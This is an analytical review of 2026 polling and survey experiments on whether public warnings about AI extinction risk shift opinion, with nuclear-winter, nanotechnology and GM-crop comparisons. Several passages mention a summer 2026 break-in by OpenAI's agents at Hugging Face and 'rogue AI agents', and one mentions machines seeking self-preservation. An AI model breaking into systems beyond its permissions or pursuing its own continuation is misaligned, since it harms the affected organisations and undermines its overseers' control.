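The two largest figures on extinction, 63 and 73 per cent, have no earlier results for comparison. According to Landymore's headline, most Americans are "now" terrified, and *Majority of Americans see risk AI could destroy humanity* (The Express Tribune, 2026) places the result "in the wake of warnings from industry figures". Both suggest a change, but the Politico poll measured opinion only in September.

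Comparing polls that ask different questions can give a false impression of a dramatic rise. In 2026, 27 per cent of American voters told one pollster in early June that extinction by AI was likely, 45 per cent told YouGov in spring that they were concerned about it, and the September polls found 63 and 73 per cent. Someone who thinks there is a one-in-five chance of disaster could easily be in the last three groups but not the first, because she might well call the risk moderate and say she was concerned without calling extinction likely. A comment in the online discussion *Don't worry, there's still time to polarize it* makes a related criticism of YouGov's question, that "how concerned" doesn't separate how likely people think extinction is from how bad it would be. Milder wording also produces higher figures. YouGov found 75 per cent of British adults concerned that AI could "eventually"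 pose a threat to humanity, while the British series on the most likely causes of extinction has never produced a figure close to that.

In March, 80 per cent of respondents told Quinnipiac they were concerned about AI, and in September 73 per cent were concerned that it could threaten human survival. The seven-point difference does not show that concern fell, because the second question covered only one of the many reasons people can be concerned about AI.

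That leaves two pairs of polls that used the same question before and after 8 September, and neither shows much change. Between the two Reuters/Ipsos polls, the share who thought AI was having a negative impact rose by three points to its highest level since the series began in March. With 1,277 respondents in September, a change of that size could be due to chance. If the whole rise was real and the warnings caused it, they would have changed the minds of about one in 23 of the 69% who had followed the news.

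Quinnipiac's two polls moved the other way, from 55 per cent expecting more harm than good in March to 53 per cent in September, which Quinnipiac calls little changed. The polls were six months apart, so a fall over the summer could have hidden a rise in September. *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), from the Annenberg Public Policy Center at the University of Pennsylvania, reports a panel survey that makes a large summer fall less likely. The centre interviewed the same 1,241 people in February and March and again in June and July. The share who expected AI's impact on the United States to be negative went from 42 to 40 per cent, a change that could easily be due to chance. Opinion before the warnings was therefore fairly steady, which makes it a good baseline, although the centre's second round ended seven weeks before Coxon resigned.

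General questions like these are a weak way to measure the effect of a warning about extinction. People who already thought AI was harming society, because of jobs or deepfakes, would answer "negative" both before and after the warning, even if it made them more afraid of extinction. YouGov's question is the one that would detect that change.

YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that 61 per cent of liberals were concerned in the September 2026 reading of that question, up from 42 per cent in 2023, while conservatives had hardly moved. About a quarter of Americans call themselves liberal, so a rise of 19 points among them adds about five points to the national figure, which was 43 or 46 per cent in 2023. If nobody else had changed their mind since then, the national figure would now be about 48 or 51 per cent, three to six points above the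 April 2026 reading. This is a rough estimate, and moderates could have pushed the figure higher or lower. Some of the rise since April may also have come before Coxon said anything, because the previous reading was five months old.

YouGov thinks that worry increased. It titled its report on a poll taken with the *Economist* from 18 to 21 September *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026), and published *Britons are increasingly worried about the impact of AI* after the same series of warnings. Most plausibly, concern about extinction rose by a few points in the United States in 2026, some of that rise came in September, and people's overall view of AI changed very little.

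The September polls found strong support for slowing AI down. In the Reuters/Ipsos poll, 55 per cent thought slower development would be a good thing and 13 per cent a bad one. Quinnipiac offered four options. Of those polled, 30 per cent wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until someone could evaluate their safety, and 47 per cent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026) also found that Americans wanted to slow development but not stop it. But in the Politico poll, 48 per cent agreed that AI was now advanced enough to justify a pause. The results differ partly because people who would prefer to slow down can't choose that answer when the only options are pausing and carrying on.

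Most Americans already wanted tighter control of AI before Amodei and Coxon spoke, so their warnings probably did not create this majority. In March, 74 per cent told Quinnipiac that the government was not doing enough to regulate AI, and in April, 75 per cent told YouGov that AI should be more regulated. Most people already supported what the two called for, as was also true of the mutual test ban in the 1950s and the nuclear freeze in 1983.

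### The break-ins, data centres and jobs

Even the small rise in September has possible explanations other than the warnings, including the break-in by OpenAI's agents that summer. The Reuters/Ipsos comparison partly accounts for the break-in, because its baseline includes answers from August, when people could already have heard about it. But the comparison doesn't rule out that the break-in made people readier to believe Coxon. YouGov's comparison with April and Quinnipiac's with March cover the whole summer, so the break-in could account for as much of any change as the warnings do. Quinnipiac opened its September report by referring to "recent warnings about rogue AI agents", which shows how closely the warnings and the break-in had become linked.

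In the Annenberg panel, opposition to building new data centres in people's own area rose from 49 to 61 per cent between the spring and summer interviews. The increase was the same size among people who answered both times, so a change in who took part can't explain it. Yet those people did not become any more negative about AI's impact on the country, perhaps because people can object to data centres for reasons unrelated to AI. In Quinnipiac's March survey, 72 per cent of people who opposed a data centre in their community gave electricity costs as part of the reason, 64 per cent water use and 41 per cent noise.

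This counts against the simplest version of Lichtenberg's account, in which the backlash against data centres prepared people to accept warnings about AI itself. Any such effect was not visible by mid-July. The backlash may instead have made people distrust the companies, or made journalists keener to cover the companies' critics, but the panel survey did not measure either.

Worry about jobs grew too, but how much depends on the question. Quinnipiac University Poll (2026) shows the share of Americans who thought AI would reduce job opportunities rising from 56 per cent in April 2025 to 70 per cent in March 2026. Over the same period the share of workers concerned that AI might make their own job obsolete rose from 21 to 30 per cent. YouGov, by contrast, has asked workers since July 2023 whether they are concerned about losing their job, hours or pay because of AI, and between 34 and 36 per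 cent have said yes every time. In Britain, the Work Foundation's *Public concern over employment and AI is rising* reports that 54 per cent of adults were worried about employment in 2026, 13 points more than a year before, and that a third thought AI could put their own job at risk.

Worries about jobs can affect the answers to many poll questions about AI. For its report on a poll in which 64 per cent thought AI was developing too fast, the Associated Press spoke to Ron Theusch, a truck driver in Minnesota. His main worry was that self-driving trucks would replace him, though he also mentioned the *Terminator* films, in which robots try to wipe out humanity. Fear of either job loss or extinction could lead someone to say AI is developing too fast, and a pollster who asks only about speed can't tell which did. About eight in ten adults in that poll thought it extremely or very important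 for the government to keep AI under human control, and about as many said the same of protecting workers.

When Quinnipiac asked people which danger concerned them more, 52 per cent said humans using AI to harm humanity and 33 per cent said AI agents doing so on their own. Coxon's warning was largely about the second danger.

### October to December

The polling after September gives little evidence of whether the rise in concern lasted. AP-NORC released its results on 8 October, but its interviews had ended ten days earlier. At the start of October, *New YouGov polls find Brits really don't like — or trust — AI companies* (Hale, 2026) reported that three in five Britons were not fans of the AI giants. Later that month, YouGov's *Britons are concerned about AI* found that people were mainly concerned about privacy and trust, and that half used AI every week. Neither result is about extinction,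 but they suggest that dislike of the companies outlasted the headlines and did not stop people using the products.

YouGov's earlier figures give some reason to expect the rise to fade. Concern about extinction was ten points lower in late 2024 than in April 2023, although AI had become much more capable. This rise may last longer, however, because the public had seen no real accident in 2023 but had seen several by autumn 2026, when the companies' own leaders were also asking for a slowdown. The next result from YouGov's repeated question will be more informative than an alarming result from another new one.

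### Concern without salience

*The Argument*, an American magazine, surveyed 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026. Its article *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reports that 27 per cent thought humanity was likely to go extinct because of AI. In the same poll, only 6 per cent put AI among their top two issues.

A quarter of all voters thought extinction likely but did not rank AI as a top issue, which leaves about 2 per cent who thought it likely and did. So about one in 14 of the people who expected AI to end humanity ranked it as a top issue, compared with about one in 18 of everyone else (4 of the remaining 73 per cent). The published figures are rounded, so this difference is too small to rely on. Believing that AI would probably kill everyone seems to have made people barely more likely to rank it as a top issue, and many who did rank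 it highly were presumably thinking about something else, such as their jobs.

The title goes too far in saying that these voters "don't care". Each voter could name only two issues, and a person can care about AI and still put the cost of living and health care first. Some who said that extinction was likely may have been thinking of a distant future, since the figure includes no date. Others may have agreed with a grim statement without much thought. Probably few of those who called extinction likely have changed any plans because of it.

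In 1950s polls about nuclear testing, far more people expressed interest when pollsters raised the subject than named it unprompted. Polls about AI show the same gap. When AP-NORC asked about human control of AI, about eight in ten called it very important. When *The Argument* had voters choose among issues, 6 per cent chose AI. The dates and samples differ, but no event between June and September could plausibly account for a gap that wide. The 6 per cent is more useful to politicians deciding what to spend time on, because it is closer to the share of votes the issue might move.

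Lakshya Jain, who directs the magazine's political data, thinks the danger will stay theoretical to voters until they see its effects in their own lives, and that opinion could then shift quickly. He compares it to abortion. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* in 2022 did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans, and opinion collapsed only after the ruling. His colleague Kobe Yank-Jacobs worries that AI will matter to voters only after a crisis. Some results fit this view. Voters in the poll opposed banning automation in most industries, but not in software engineering and manufacturing, which are already the most exposed to AI.

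The summer's break-ins and the September warnings partly tested Jain's idea, but the September results described here cover only AI and don't compare it with other issues. Asking voters the same ranking question again after the midterm elections would show whether the 6 per cent had changed after 69 per cent of the country followed the news. AI did enter the campaign that autumn through data centres, which Coxon had said little about. The Associated Press reported that data centres had become prominent in major races, and most people who opposed them were concerned about the price of electricity.

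## Experiments on the message: does reading a warning change minds?

Survey experiments can separate a warning's effect from that of other news, which polls taken before and after the warning can't. Researchers randomly assign people to read different texts, so any difference in their answers that is too large to be chance must come from the texts. Most such tests of warnings about AI and nuclear war found that a warning shifts beliefs a little within minutes of reading. There is much less evidence that it changes what people do, or what they think a month later.

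### The wording of the pause question

Two weeks after the pause letter of March 2023, YouGov randomly split 1,000 American adults into three groups and asked whether they supported a six-month pause on some kinds of AI development. One group saw only the question. The second first read that more than 1,000 technology leaders had signed a letter calling for a pause and citing "profound risks to society and humanity". The third read the same sentence, followed by critics' reply that the letter overstated the risks and threatened valuable research. Support was 57 per cent among those who saw only the question, 61 per cent among those who read about the letter, and 60 per cent among those who also read the critics' reply.

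With about 333 people in each group, the gap between 57 and 61 per cent could easily be due to chance. The margin of error for one group is 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 333), or about 5.3 points. For the difference between two groups it is √2 times larger, about 7.4 points. The effect of mentioning the letter could therefore be anywhere from a 3-point drop in support to an 11-point rise. YouGov would have needed roughly 2,400 people per group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a true effect of four points.

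YouGov concluded that the wording made little difference, which is fair if a difference of less than about ten points counts as little. Many people who saw the question alone had presumably already heard of the letter, so the experiment measured the effect of being reminded of the warning more than the effect of hearing it for the first time.

The circumstances of the poll mattered more than the wording. A few days earlier, YouGov had asked more than 20,000 adults the version that mentioned only the letter, and 69 per cent had supported a pause, eight points more than in the experiment. That gap is too large to be due to chance. The letter was fresher news then, and people had just answered a question about AI overtaking human intelligence, whereas those in the experiment had just considered nine ways in which humanity might end.

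Later that April, Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, found 51 per cent in favour among 2,444 adults. Its question mentioned only "some" technology leaders and also included the view of others who disagreed. Rethink Priorities thinks this more neutral wording may explain the lower figure. But its poll also offered a neutral answer, which 20 per cent chose, and that could explain the lower figure just as well.

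### Extinction stories and present harms

Some critics say that warnings of extinction draw attention away from harm AI is already doing, such as biased decisions and faked images. In 2023 the editors of *Nature* urged people to stop "talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", as *Big bang, low bar* recounts. Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, tested this claim in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). They ran three online experiments between February and June 2024 with 10,800 people, all but 1,500 of them American.

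One group read five headlines, with their opening lines, about AI as a threat to humanity. Another read about present harms, another about AI's benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that all the texts had the same tone. Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing each kind of outcome. In the second and third experiments they also rated how likely the outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

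The extinction headlines made people think AI more capable of causing a catastrophe. On a five-point scale, the rating rose by 0.28 in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or 6 to 7 per cent of the scale's range. The third experiment also used a ten-point scale, on which the rise of 0.31 was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests. Hoes and Gilardi made this correction because they had registered 69 predictions in advance, and at the usual threshold three or four of these would look significant by chance alone.

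The results for present harms were mixed. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction rated AI 0.18 points more capable of causing present harms, the opposite of what the critics would predict. In the second, they rated the impact of present harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. This is the best evidence for the critics in the paper, though it narrowly missed significance after correction. In the third experiment, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random, the rating rose by 0.11 points. The published figures imply a margin of error of about 0.3 points, so the headlines are unlikely to have lowered the rating by more than 0.2.

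People in every group thought AI was more capable of causing present harms than extinction, and more likely to cause them. The University of Zurich's press release *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* simplifies this a little, because participants thought the impact would be about equally large if either happened.

Hoes and Gilardi studied readers, but many critics are worried about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review, treats the result as evidence against distraction in individuals but notes that it leaves open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. Ministers have limited time and research funders have limited budgets, so a focus on extinction risk could displace their other work even if no voter cared less about biased software. Testing that would require records of budgets and meetings.

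### Warnings tested without a control group

Several studies of AI warnings asked people the same questions before and after a warning, without a comparison group. Existential Risk Observatory's *Paper Summary* describes one by Alexia Georgiadis, who worked for the Observatory, which campaigns to raise public awareness of existential risks. She recruited 500 American and Dutch adults through the survey-recruitment website Prolific and ran ten surveys of 50 people each. Participants estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction in the next century, watched or read one news item, and then estimated it again. The items included a video of Elon Musk's warnings, a CNN report on Stephen Hawking's, and articles from *Vox* and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*. The average estimate rose from 13.5 to 20.3 per cent, and videos raised it more than articles did.

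Some of that rise may be politeness, since people who have just watched a video about a danger can easily guess which answer the researcher hopes for when they are asked the same question again. The study's other measure is even weaker. Participants listed events that might cause extinction, and Georgiadis counted an effect whenever someone moved AI up the list or added it, which 40 per cent did on average. But she grouped people who moved AI down the list with those who left it in place, so random reordering would still have produced a positive result.

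In a pilot study, Wilson had people read a three-minute article on superintelligence and then asked how it had changed their concern about catastrophic risks from AI. Fifty-two per cent said they were moderately or much more concerned. People are poor judges of how much a text has changed their views, and the study did not measure their concern beforehand.

Kestin and Soares (2026), in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, surveyed the audience at a Harvard talk in March 2026. The speaker was Nate Soares, who runs the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an organisation that warns that AI could cause human extinction. His talk drew on his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments. About 180 people came, and 89 answered the survey both before and after the event.

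Their median estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction, or something similarly permanent, rose from 50 to 70 per cent. That overstates the change, because people chose from seven broad bands and the median moved up only one. The mean rose by about six points, and 54 of the 89 gave the same answer both times. Nine of the 15 people who had heard only a little about the subject raised their estimate and none lowered it, while two of the ten self-described experts lowered theirs and none raised it.

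Even before the talk, 93 per cent of this unusual audience agreed that preventing extinction by AI should be a global priority, compared with 70 per cent of American voters in a 2023 poll. Another 40 people answered only the first survey, and if the unconvinced were likelier to leave early, the true shift was smaller than measured. Still, newcomers changed their views much more than people who had already heard the argument. Zaller's theory would predict this, since people who already have many considerations on a subject change less when they meet one more.

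*What's scaring people about AI?*, Travis M.'s study for the website Clearer Thinking, found no such change. In October 2025, 403 Americans read descriptions of 16 dangers from AI, including superintelligence, and rated their concern about each. Their general concern about AI was no higher at the end than at the start. The result probably differs from Georgiadis's because the two studies asked different questions. She asked about extinction, which few of her participants would have connected with AI, whereas most of the Clearer Thinking participants were already highly concerned about AI's effects on society.

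### Experts who read Bill Joy

Field (2025), in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?*, tested warnings on people who work on AI. ("P(doom)" is slang for the probability of an AI catastrophe.) He emailed about 1,090 researchers and engineers, of whom 111 began the survey and 87 continued past the reading.

Each participant read one of four texts, chosen at random. The first came from Bill Joy's 2000 essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us*, which focuses on technologies other than AI. The second was by Stuart Russell, who co-wrote a leading AI textbook, and the third was *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner's vivid account of the near future. The control text was a *Wired* article about AI that did not mention extinction or superhuman machines. Before and after reading, participants rated their agreement with nine statements, such as "We can always just turn off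 our AIs if they behave badly".

Concern rose slightly, but by too little to rule out chance, and no text was clearly more effective than the others. Readers found Russell's the most convincing. The study was too small to support Field's interpretation that experts hold settled worldviews that resist argument. About 22 people read each text, and answers typically varied by 1.2 points on a five-point scale, so two groups would have had to differ by about 0.7 of a point to rule out chance. Comparing people with their own earlier answers lowers that threshold, but probably not to the quarter of a point that Hoes and Gilardi found among ordinary readers. Joy's essay may therefore have had an effect of the usual size on these experts that the study could not detect.

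Field also suggests that many experts are sceptical because they don't know the arguments. In his survey, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name. The term refers to the idea that machines with very different goals would all seek things like self-preservation. Those who knew such terms were more worried, but people who worry about AI are also more likely to read about it. Only the survey's reading test could have separated the two explanations, and it was too small to do so.

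### Information about nuclear winter

*Public awareness of nuclear winter and implications for escalation control* (Ingram, 2023) tested how information about nuclear winter, the subject of Carl Sagan's 1983 warning, affects public opinion. The study, conducted for the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at the University of Cambridge, surveyed 1,500 people in Britain and 1,500 in the United States. Half of each sample, the informed group, answered questions about nuclear winter and then saw two infographics for a minute. These gave a recent estimate of how many people would starve after nuclear wars of various sizes and noted that scientists dispute the scale. Everyone then read a fictional news story in which Russia uses three nuclear weapons in Ukraine, and said how the West should respond.

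The University of Cambridge announced that a brief look at the latest data "deepens doubts over nuclear retaliation". In the United States, 158 of the 750 people who had not seen the infographics supported a nuclear strike on Russia, compared with 131 of the 750 who had, a drop from 21.1 to 17.5 per cent. In Britain the numbers were 157 and 135, a drop from 20.9 to 18.0 per cent. (Ingram's report swaps the two countries on one page, but the British percentages that SciTechDaily published show which figures belong to which country.) Ingram gives the drops as 16 and 13 per cent, which sound larger because he measures them relative to the small number of supporters.

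He also calls the results statistically significant. But with 750 people in each group, the margin of error for the difference is about four points, so neither country's result passes the usual test alone. The combined result does pass. Support was 21.0 per cent among the 1,500 uninformed people and 17.7 per cent among the 1,500 informed ones, a difference of 3.3 points with a margin of error of 2.8 points.

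Ingram's summary emphasises supporters of the governing parties, among whom support for a strike was a third lower in the informed group. Among Democrats it was 15.8 per cent rather than 24.6. Democrats account for the whole American effect, because the informed group had 30 fewer supporters of a strike among Democrats but only 27 fewer in the American sample as a whole. Support among everyone else was, if anything, slightly higher. Democrats made up more than half of the sample, a larger share than in the country, so a national effect would probably be smaller than Ingram's. A reader commenting on the Existential Risk Observatory summary made the same point about Prolific, which Ingram also used, noting that 74 per cent of its users had voted for Joe Biden over Donald Trump.

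Thinking about mass death may also have caused some of the effect, because the informed group had just estimated how many people would die from blast, radiation and hunger, and the infographics covered direct deaths too. Other experiments point in the same direction, though. World BEYOND War's *Awareness of the Specific Harm Caused by Nuclear Weapons Reduces Americans' Support*, an anti-war campaign's summary of two survey experiments, reports that vivid information about the effects of a strike made Americans less willing to support one.

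### Whether extinction warnings mobilise people

Campaigners need people to act on a warning as well as believe it. In *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) argue that warnings of extinction don't get people to act, and that campaigns should talk about jobs and children instead. They work for the Seismic Foundation, which campaigns on AI risk; Blue State, a campaign agency; and the Centre for Future Generations, a think tank. Their conclusion runs against their own experience, since they say that early warnings of mortal danger moved them to act.

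An October 2025 survey tested 18 messages on 1,063 Americans, three on each of six themes. Each person saw 15 sets of four messages and picked the most and least compelling in each set. Messages about jobs ranked highest, followed by those about children. Weapons of mass destruction did moderately well, ahead of inequality and mental health, and extinction came last. Extinction was the worst or second-worst theme in most groups, though it came fourth among people aged 18 to 24.

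This method ranks messages well because people can't call all of them important, but it doesn't show whether any of them works. The ranking could be the same if all 18 messages left people indifferent or if all 18 led them to sign petitions. Participants also didn't have to act on any of the messages. This matters because people in the team's own focus groups cared deeply about jobs but rarely saw them as a political matter, and often thought it was up to them to retrain.

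The low rank of extinction is probably real, because it also appears in the Clearer Thinking study, where superintelligence came 13th of the 16 dangers. Job losses came fourth, though the gap between the two was small. Misinformation, scams and authoritarian control worried people more than either.

Trippenbach and colleagues explain the result partly by terror management theory, which holds that people defend themselves against reminders of death by avoiding or rejecting them. They concede that they have no direct evidence of this for AI. Two findings count against it. Weapons of mass destruction also bring death to mind, yet they ranked higher in the same study. And when Rethink Priorities asked people why they disagreed with the extinction statement of May 2023, 36 per cent said other problems mattered more, often naming climate change, and 22 per cent said AI was not a threat yet. Many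 objected to the statement's comparison of AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who answer that nuclear war is worse are thinking about death, but they find AI a remote or implausible cause of it. That better fits another explanation from Trippenbach and colleagues, that people engage with dangers they can connect to their own lives.

Trippenbach and colleagues agree with Hoes and Gilardi on a good deal, though their papers can seem opposed. Both teams found that present harms matter more to people than extinction. Trippenbach and colleagues don't claim that extinction warnings distract anyone, and a message that people ignore is unlikely to distract them. Hoes and Gilardi did not ask which headlines would make someone contact a politician. Their first experiment did invite participants to sign a petition for responsible AI development, but their article focuses on the ratings.

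Trippenbach and colleagues disagree with Hoes and Gilardi about whether people accept the message. Trippenbach and colleagues expect most of the public to dismiss a stark warning of extinction, but Hoes and Gilardi's readers became slightly more convinced that AI could cause a catastrophe, and Georgiadis's participants moved the same way. The evidence on this question favours Hoes and Gilardi. On mobilisation, the low ranking in the message test and the small share of voters who put AI among their top issues both favour Trippenbach and colleagues. An experiment would settle much of the rest if it gave random groups a message about extinction, a message about jobs or no message, and then counted who signed a real petition.

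It would not show whether their strategy will work. They hope that public anger about jobs and children will produce rules, such as safety testing before release, that also protect against catastrophe. They admit that the anger might produce only age limits for chatbots.

### Attention, time and opposing voices

The table shows who ran the main studies, what they compared and whether participants heard the other side.

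| Study | Run by | Comparison | Opposing argument |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouGov | Polling company | Random group that saw only the question | In one of the three wordings |
| Hoes and Gilardi | University of Zurich | Random group that read nothing | None |
| Georgiadis, for the Existential Risk Observatory | Advocacy group | The same people minutes earlier | None |
| Kestin and Soares | The event's moderator and its speaker | The same people before the talk | Raised by the moderator |
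| Field | Researcher on an AI safety fellowship | Random group that read an ordinary news story | None |
| Ingram | Research centre on extinction risks | Random group that saw no infographics | Fictional experts for and against retaliation |
| Trippenbach and colleagues | Campaign groups and a think tank | The other 17 messages | None |

Participants in these studies read the warning because that was their task, and the Harvard audience had come to hear one. Most people who see a headline don't stop to read the story. If a fifth of a country watched Georgiadis's videos as attentively as her participants did, and the rest saw nothing, the national average would rise by 1.4 points rather than 6.8. But a real warning can reach the same person many times and through friends, which none of these studies tried to reproduce.

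Public warnings also meet rebuttals. *Ten Years of Collaboration and a New Approach to Nuclear Public Opinion*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, describes an experiment in which the political scientists Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino gave Americans competing arguments for and against using nuclear weapons. Valentino says that counterarguments largely "washed out" the effect of most messages. Legal and moral arguments had little effect. The exception was a warning that an American strike would set a precedent and encourage others to use nuclear weapons against America or its allies. It still reduced support after people had read the reply. Sagan and Valentino think a message keeps its effect if it tells people something new that they consider relevant. Studies of AI warnings that omit the other side therefore probably overstate the effect, and nobody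 yet knows which AI warnings would still have an effect after a reply.

None of the researchers in the table questioned participants again later, so they can't show how long any effect lasted. The Existential Risk Observatory says earlier research found that about half of such effects persist. American concern about extinction had fallen by late 2024, which may be a reason to doubt that figure.

Ingram's survey gives a rough idea of how much people remember of a warning decades later. Before showing the informed group anything, he asked how much they knew about nuclear winter. In Britain, 5.4 per cent claimed a good knowledge of it from the debates of the 1980s, compared with 3.2 per cent from recent media or films and 1.6 per cent from recent academic studies. The American figures were 9.1, 7.5 and 5.2 per cent. Forty years after Sagan's article, more people remembered the original argument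 than had noticed the research that revived it, but still fewer than one in ten.

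## Experiments on the messenger: does it matter who gives the warning?

Researchers can also attribute the same message to different people, such as a scientist, a politician or a film star, and compare the responses. Nobody seems to have published such a test for warnings of AI catastrophe. Kestin and Soares report that 96 per cent of their Harvard audience thought AI extinction risk should be a global priority after Soares's talk, but everyone there heard the same speaker, so we can't tell whether someone else giving the same talk would have had the same result. The closest experiments are on nanotechnology, GM food and AI's use of electricity.

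### Advocates who share the audience's values

In the summer of 2007, Kahan, Slovic and colleagues tested whether Americans would more readily believe a nanotechnology expert who seemed to share their values (*Biased Assimilation, Polarization, and Cultural Credibility*, 2008). They had already measured each participant's worldview on two scales. One ran from hierarchs, who favour authority and traditional roles, to egalitarians, who want a more equal society. The other ran from individualists, who want the government to leave people alone, to communitarians, who put the needs of society first.

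About 800 people read two short arguments, one for halting nanotechnology development until researchers knew more about its risks and the other for continuing it in the meantime. Each argument was attributed to a fictional policy expert at a major university, shown with a photograph and a list of books that suggested the expert's values. One expert's list included *The War on American Manhood*, and another's included *People Before Profit!* In earlier tests, other people had confirmed which values each expert seemed to hold.

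When an egalitarian expert argued for halting nanotechnology and a hierarchical expert argued for developing it, hierarchs and egalitarians disagreed more than people who had read the same arguments without names. When the experts swapped positions, the participants' opinions reversed too, and egalitarians viewed nanotechnology more favorably than hierarchs did. When both kinds of expert were equally likely to appear on either side, the gap between the two groups nearly disappeared.

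Kahan and colleagues call the swap a "complete inversion", which is true of the order but makes the effect sound larger than it was. All the group averages they report for the different worldviews lie between 3.28 and 3.76 on a six-point scale, so no expert can have moved a group by as much as half a point. Participants also knew very little about the subject. In a companion experiment, 92 per cent had heard little or nothing about nanotechnology, and an unfamiliar expert's books probably count for more when people have little else to go on. Still, every expert had a university post, and that did not bring the two sides together, because people went by whose side the expert seemed to be on.

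The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 drew on the same idea. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope's AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reports that the signatories included Johnnie Moore, an evangelical leader and early supporter of Donald Trump, and Paolo Benanti, who advises the Pope on AI. (The Future of Life Institute, which organised the statement, funds Transformer's publisher.) David Sacks, the White House's adviser on AI, had just accused Anthropic of "fear-mongering". Conservatives could therefore find someone like themselves on either side, as in the version of the experiment where the gap disappeared. If the comparison holds, the signatories may have made the issue less partisan without making anyone more worried. Polls of national concern, which barely moved after the statement, would not show a change in partisanship.

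The signatories also had fewer people to win over because most American adults already agreed with them. In the poll released with the statement, 30 per cent thought superhuman AI should never be developed, and another 34 per cent thought it should wait until it was confirmed to be safe and controllable.

### Scientists and news reports

Brodeur, Cook and Valenta (2025), in *Perceptions of Artificial Intelligence and Environmental Sustainability*, varied both the content and the source of a message. They recruited 2,142 Americans through Prolific and randomly assigned them to one of four texts or to none. Two texts explained how AI could cut the energy that buildings use, and two warned that adding AI to every Google search would take as much electricity as Ireland uses in a year. In each pair, one text cited scientific work and the other cited a news article.

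Participants then rated AI's effect on the environment from −100 (negative) to 100 (positive). People who had read no text gave it 8.5 on average. The table shows how far each text moved that rating.

| Content of the text | Attributed to scientists | Attributed to the news |
|---|---|---|
| AI can save energy | +20.4 | +20.7 |
| AI uses a great deal of energy | −28.4 | −30.4 |

The content made a difference of about 50 points, and the source made a difference of at most two. The source mattered for only one of more than a dozen other questions, which was whether people would prefer a fridge with AI. With that many comparisons, one such result is about what chance would produce.

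This was a weak test of expertise, though. The texts in each pair differed by only a few words, the scientists were unnamed, and readers could easily have assumed that a scientist had worked out the precise electricity figure attributed to "the news". Comparing a Nobel laureate with an anonymous blogger might well have produced a larger gap. Brodeur and colleagues cite an experiment on home heating by Hafner, Elmes and Read (2019) that used four messengers who differed in knowledge and trustworthiness. Again, the framing had a large effect and the messenger had none.

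Expertise therefore looks less important than shared values, although no experiment has compared the two directly. Most warnings come from people whose politics and profession the audience can identify, but Brodeur and colleagues gave their readers no such information.

### A public change of mind

Mark Lynas, a British environmental writer, helped lead the campaign against GM crops and then told the Oxford Farming Conference in 2013 that he had been wrong. Someone who admits that in public risks losing friends and allies, so people might trust him more. Or they might just find his arguments better, because he has to explain what was wrong with his old ones.

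To separate the two explanations, Lyons, Hasell and colleagues (2019), in *Conversion Messages and Attitude Change*, showed 727 American adults one of three clips from the speech. In the first, Lynas argued for GM crops. In the second, he listed his old beliefs, called them myths and gave his new ones. In the third, he also explained that he changed his mind when he realised he was defending the science on climate change while rejecting it on GM crops.

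Viewers of either conversion clip rated his arguments about 0.28 points stronger on a seven-point scale than viewers of the first clip did, but they did not find him significantly more credible. Explaining his change of mind more than doubled the clip's length but had no additional effect. Lyons and colleagues conclude that his arguments, rather than his sacrifice, persuaded people.

The evidence for this is weaker than it sounds. To measure how strong the arguments were, the researchers asked, among other things, whether each one "helped me feel confident about GM crops". That is nearly the same as asking whether viewers approved of the crops, so the two sets of answers were bound to be related. The published effects add up to an overall advantage of about 0.08 for the short conversion clip and 0.13 for the long one on the scale of attitudes to GM food, where people's scores typically varied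 by 0.75. Both advantages are smaller than the margin of error, which is roughly 0.15 with about 200 people per group in the main analysis. So the change of mind may not have made the speech any more persuasive overall.

The test of credibility also had a flaw. When the researchers asked whether the speaker had changed his mind, 54 per cent of those who had seen the ordinary clip said yes, although he had not mentioned doing so. If half the comparison group thought he was a convert, any extra trust that converts receive would be hard to detect. Unlike the ordinary clip, the conversion clips also answered the other side's objections, which tends to make any message more persuasive. According to the Annenberg Public Policy Center, Lyons credits this two-sided form for the clips' effect. A speaker who had always favoured GM crops could also have used it.

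Lynas was reassuring people, while most warnings about AI raise concern. Geoffrey Hinton also converted, from building AI to warning about it, but the experiment can't show whether people respond to that kind of conversion the same way.

### Giving something up

Some older evidence supports the idea that audiences believe insiders who sacrifice money. Lyons and colleagues cite a 1973 experiment by Donald Dutton on speakers who had given up a comfortable position, apparently out of principle. People trusted these speakers more than those who gave their organisation's official line, and changed their opinions more after hearing them. Lyons and colleagues did not find the same effect, but Lynas had lost standing with his old allies rather than a salary, and few Americans would have known who he was.

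Dutton's result is the closest match to Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic. But a sacrifice can only increase trust among people who know about it, and Coxon's post had spread widely before the press reported that he had given up his shares.

A chief executive who warns about his own product also appears to be speaking against his interest. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) reports how groups of conservative and liberal men and women responded to such warnings in late July 2026. In a dial test, people turn a dial as they listen to show how well they respond to each part of the message. The script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei as the reason to worry about catastrophe. Liberals found this fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

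By the second round, in August, the details of the OpenAI agents' break-in at Hugging Face had come out. Engagious replaced the three executives with the story of the break-in, which most participants had not heard before. Both sides took the danger much more seriously, and many participants were horrified.

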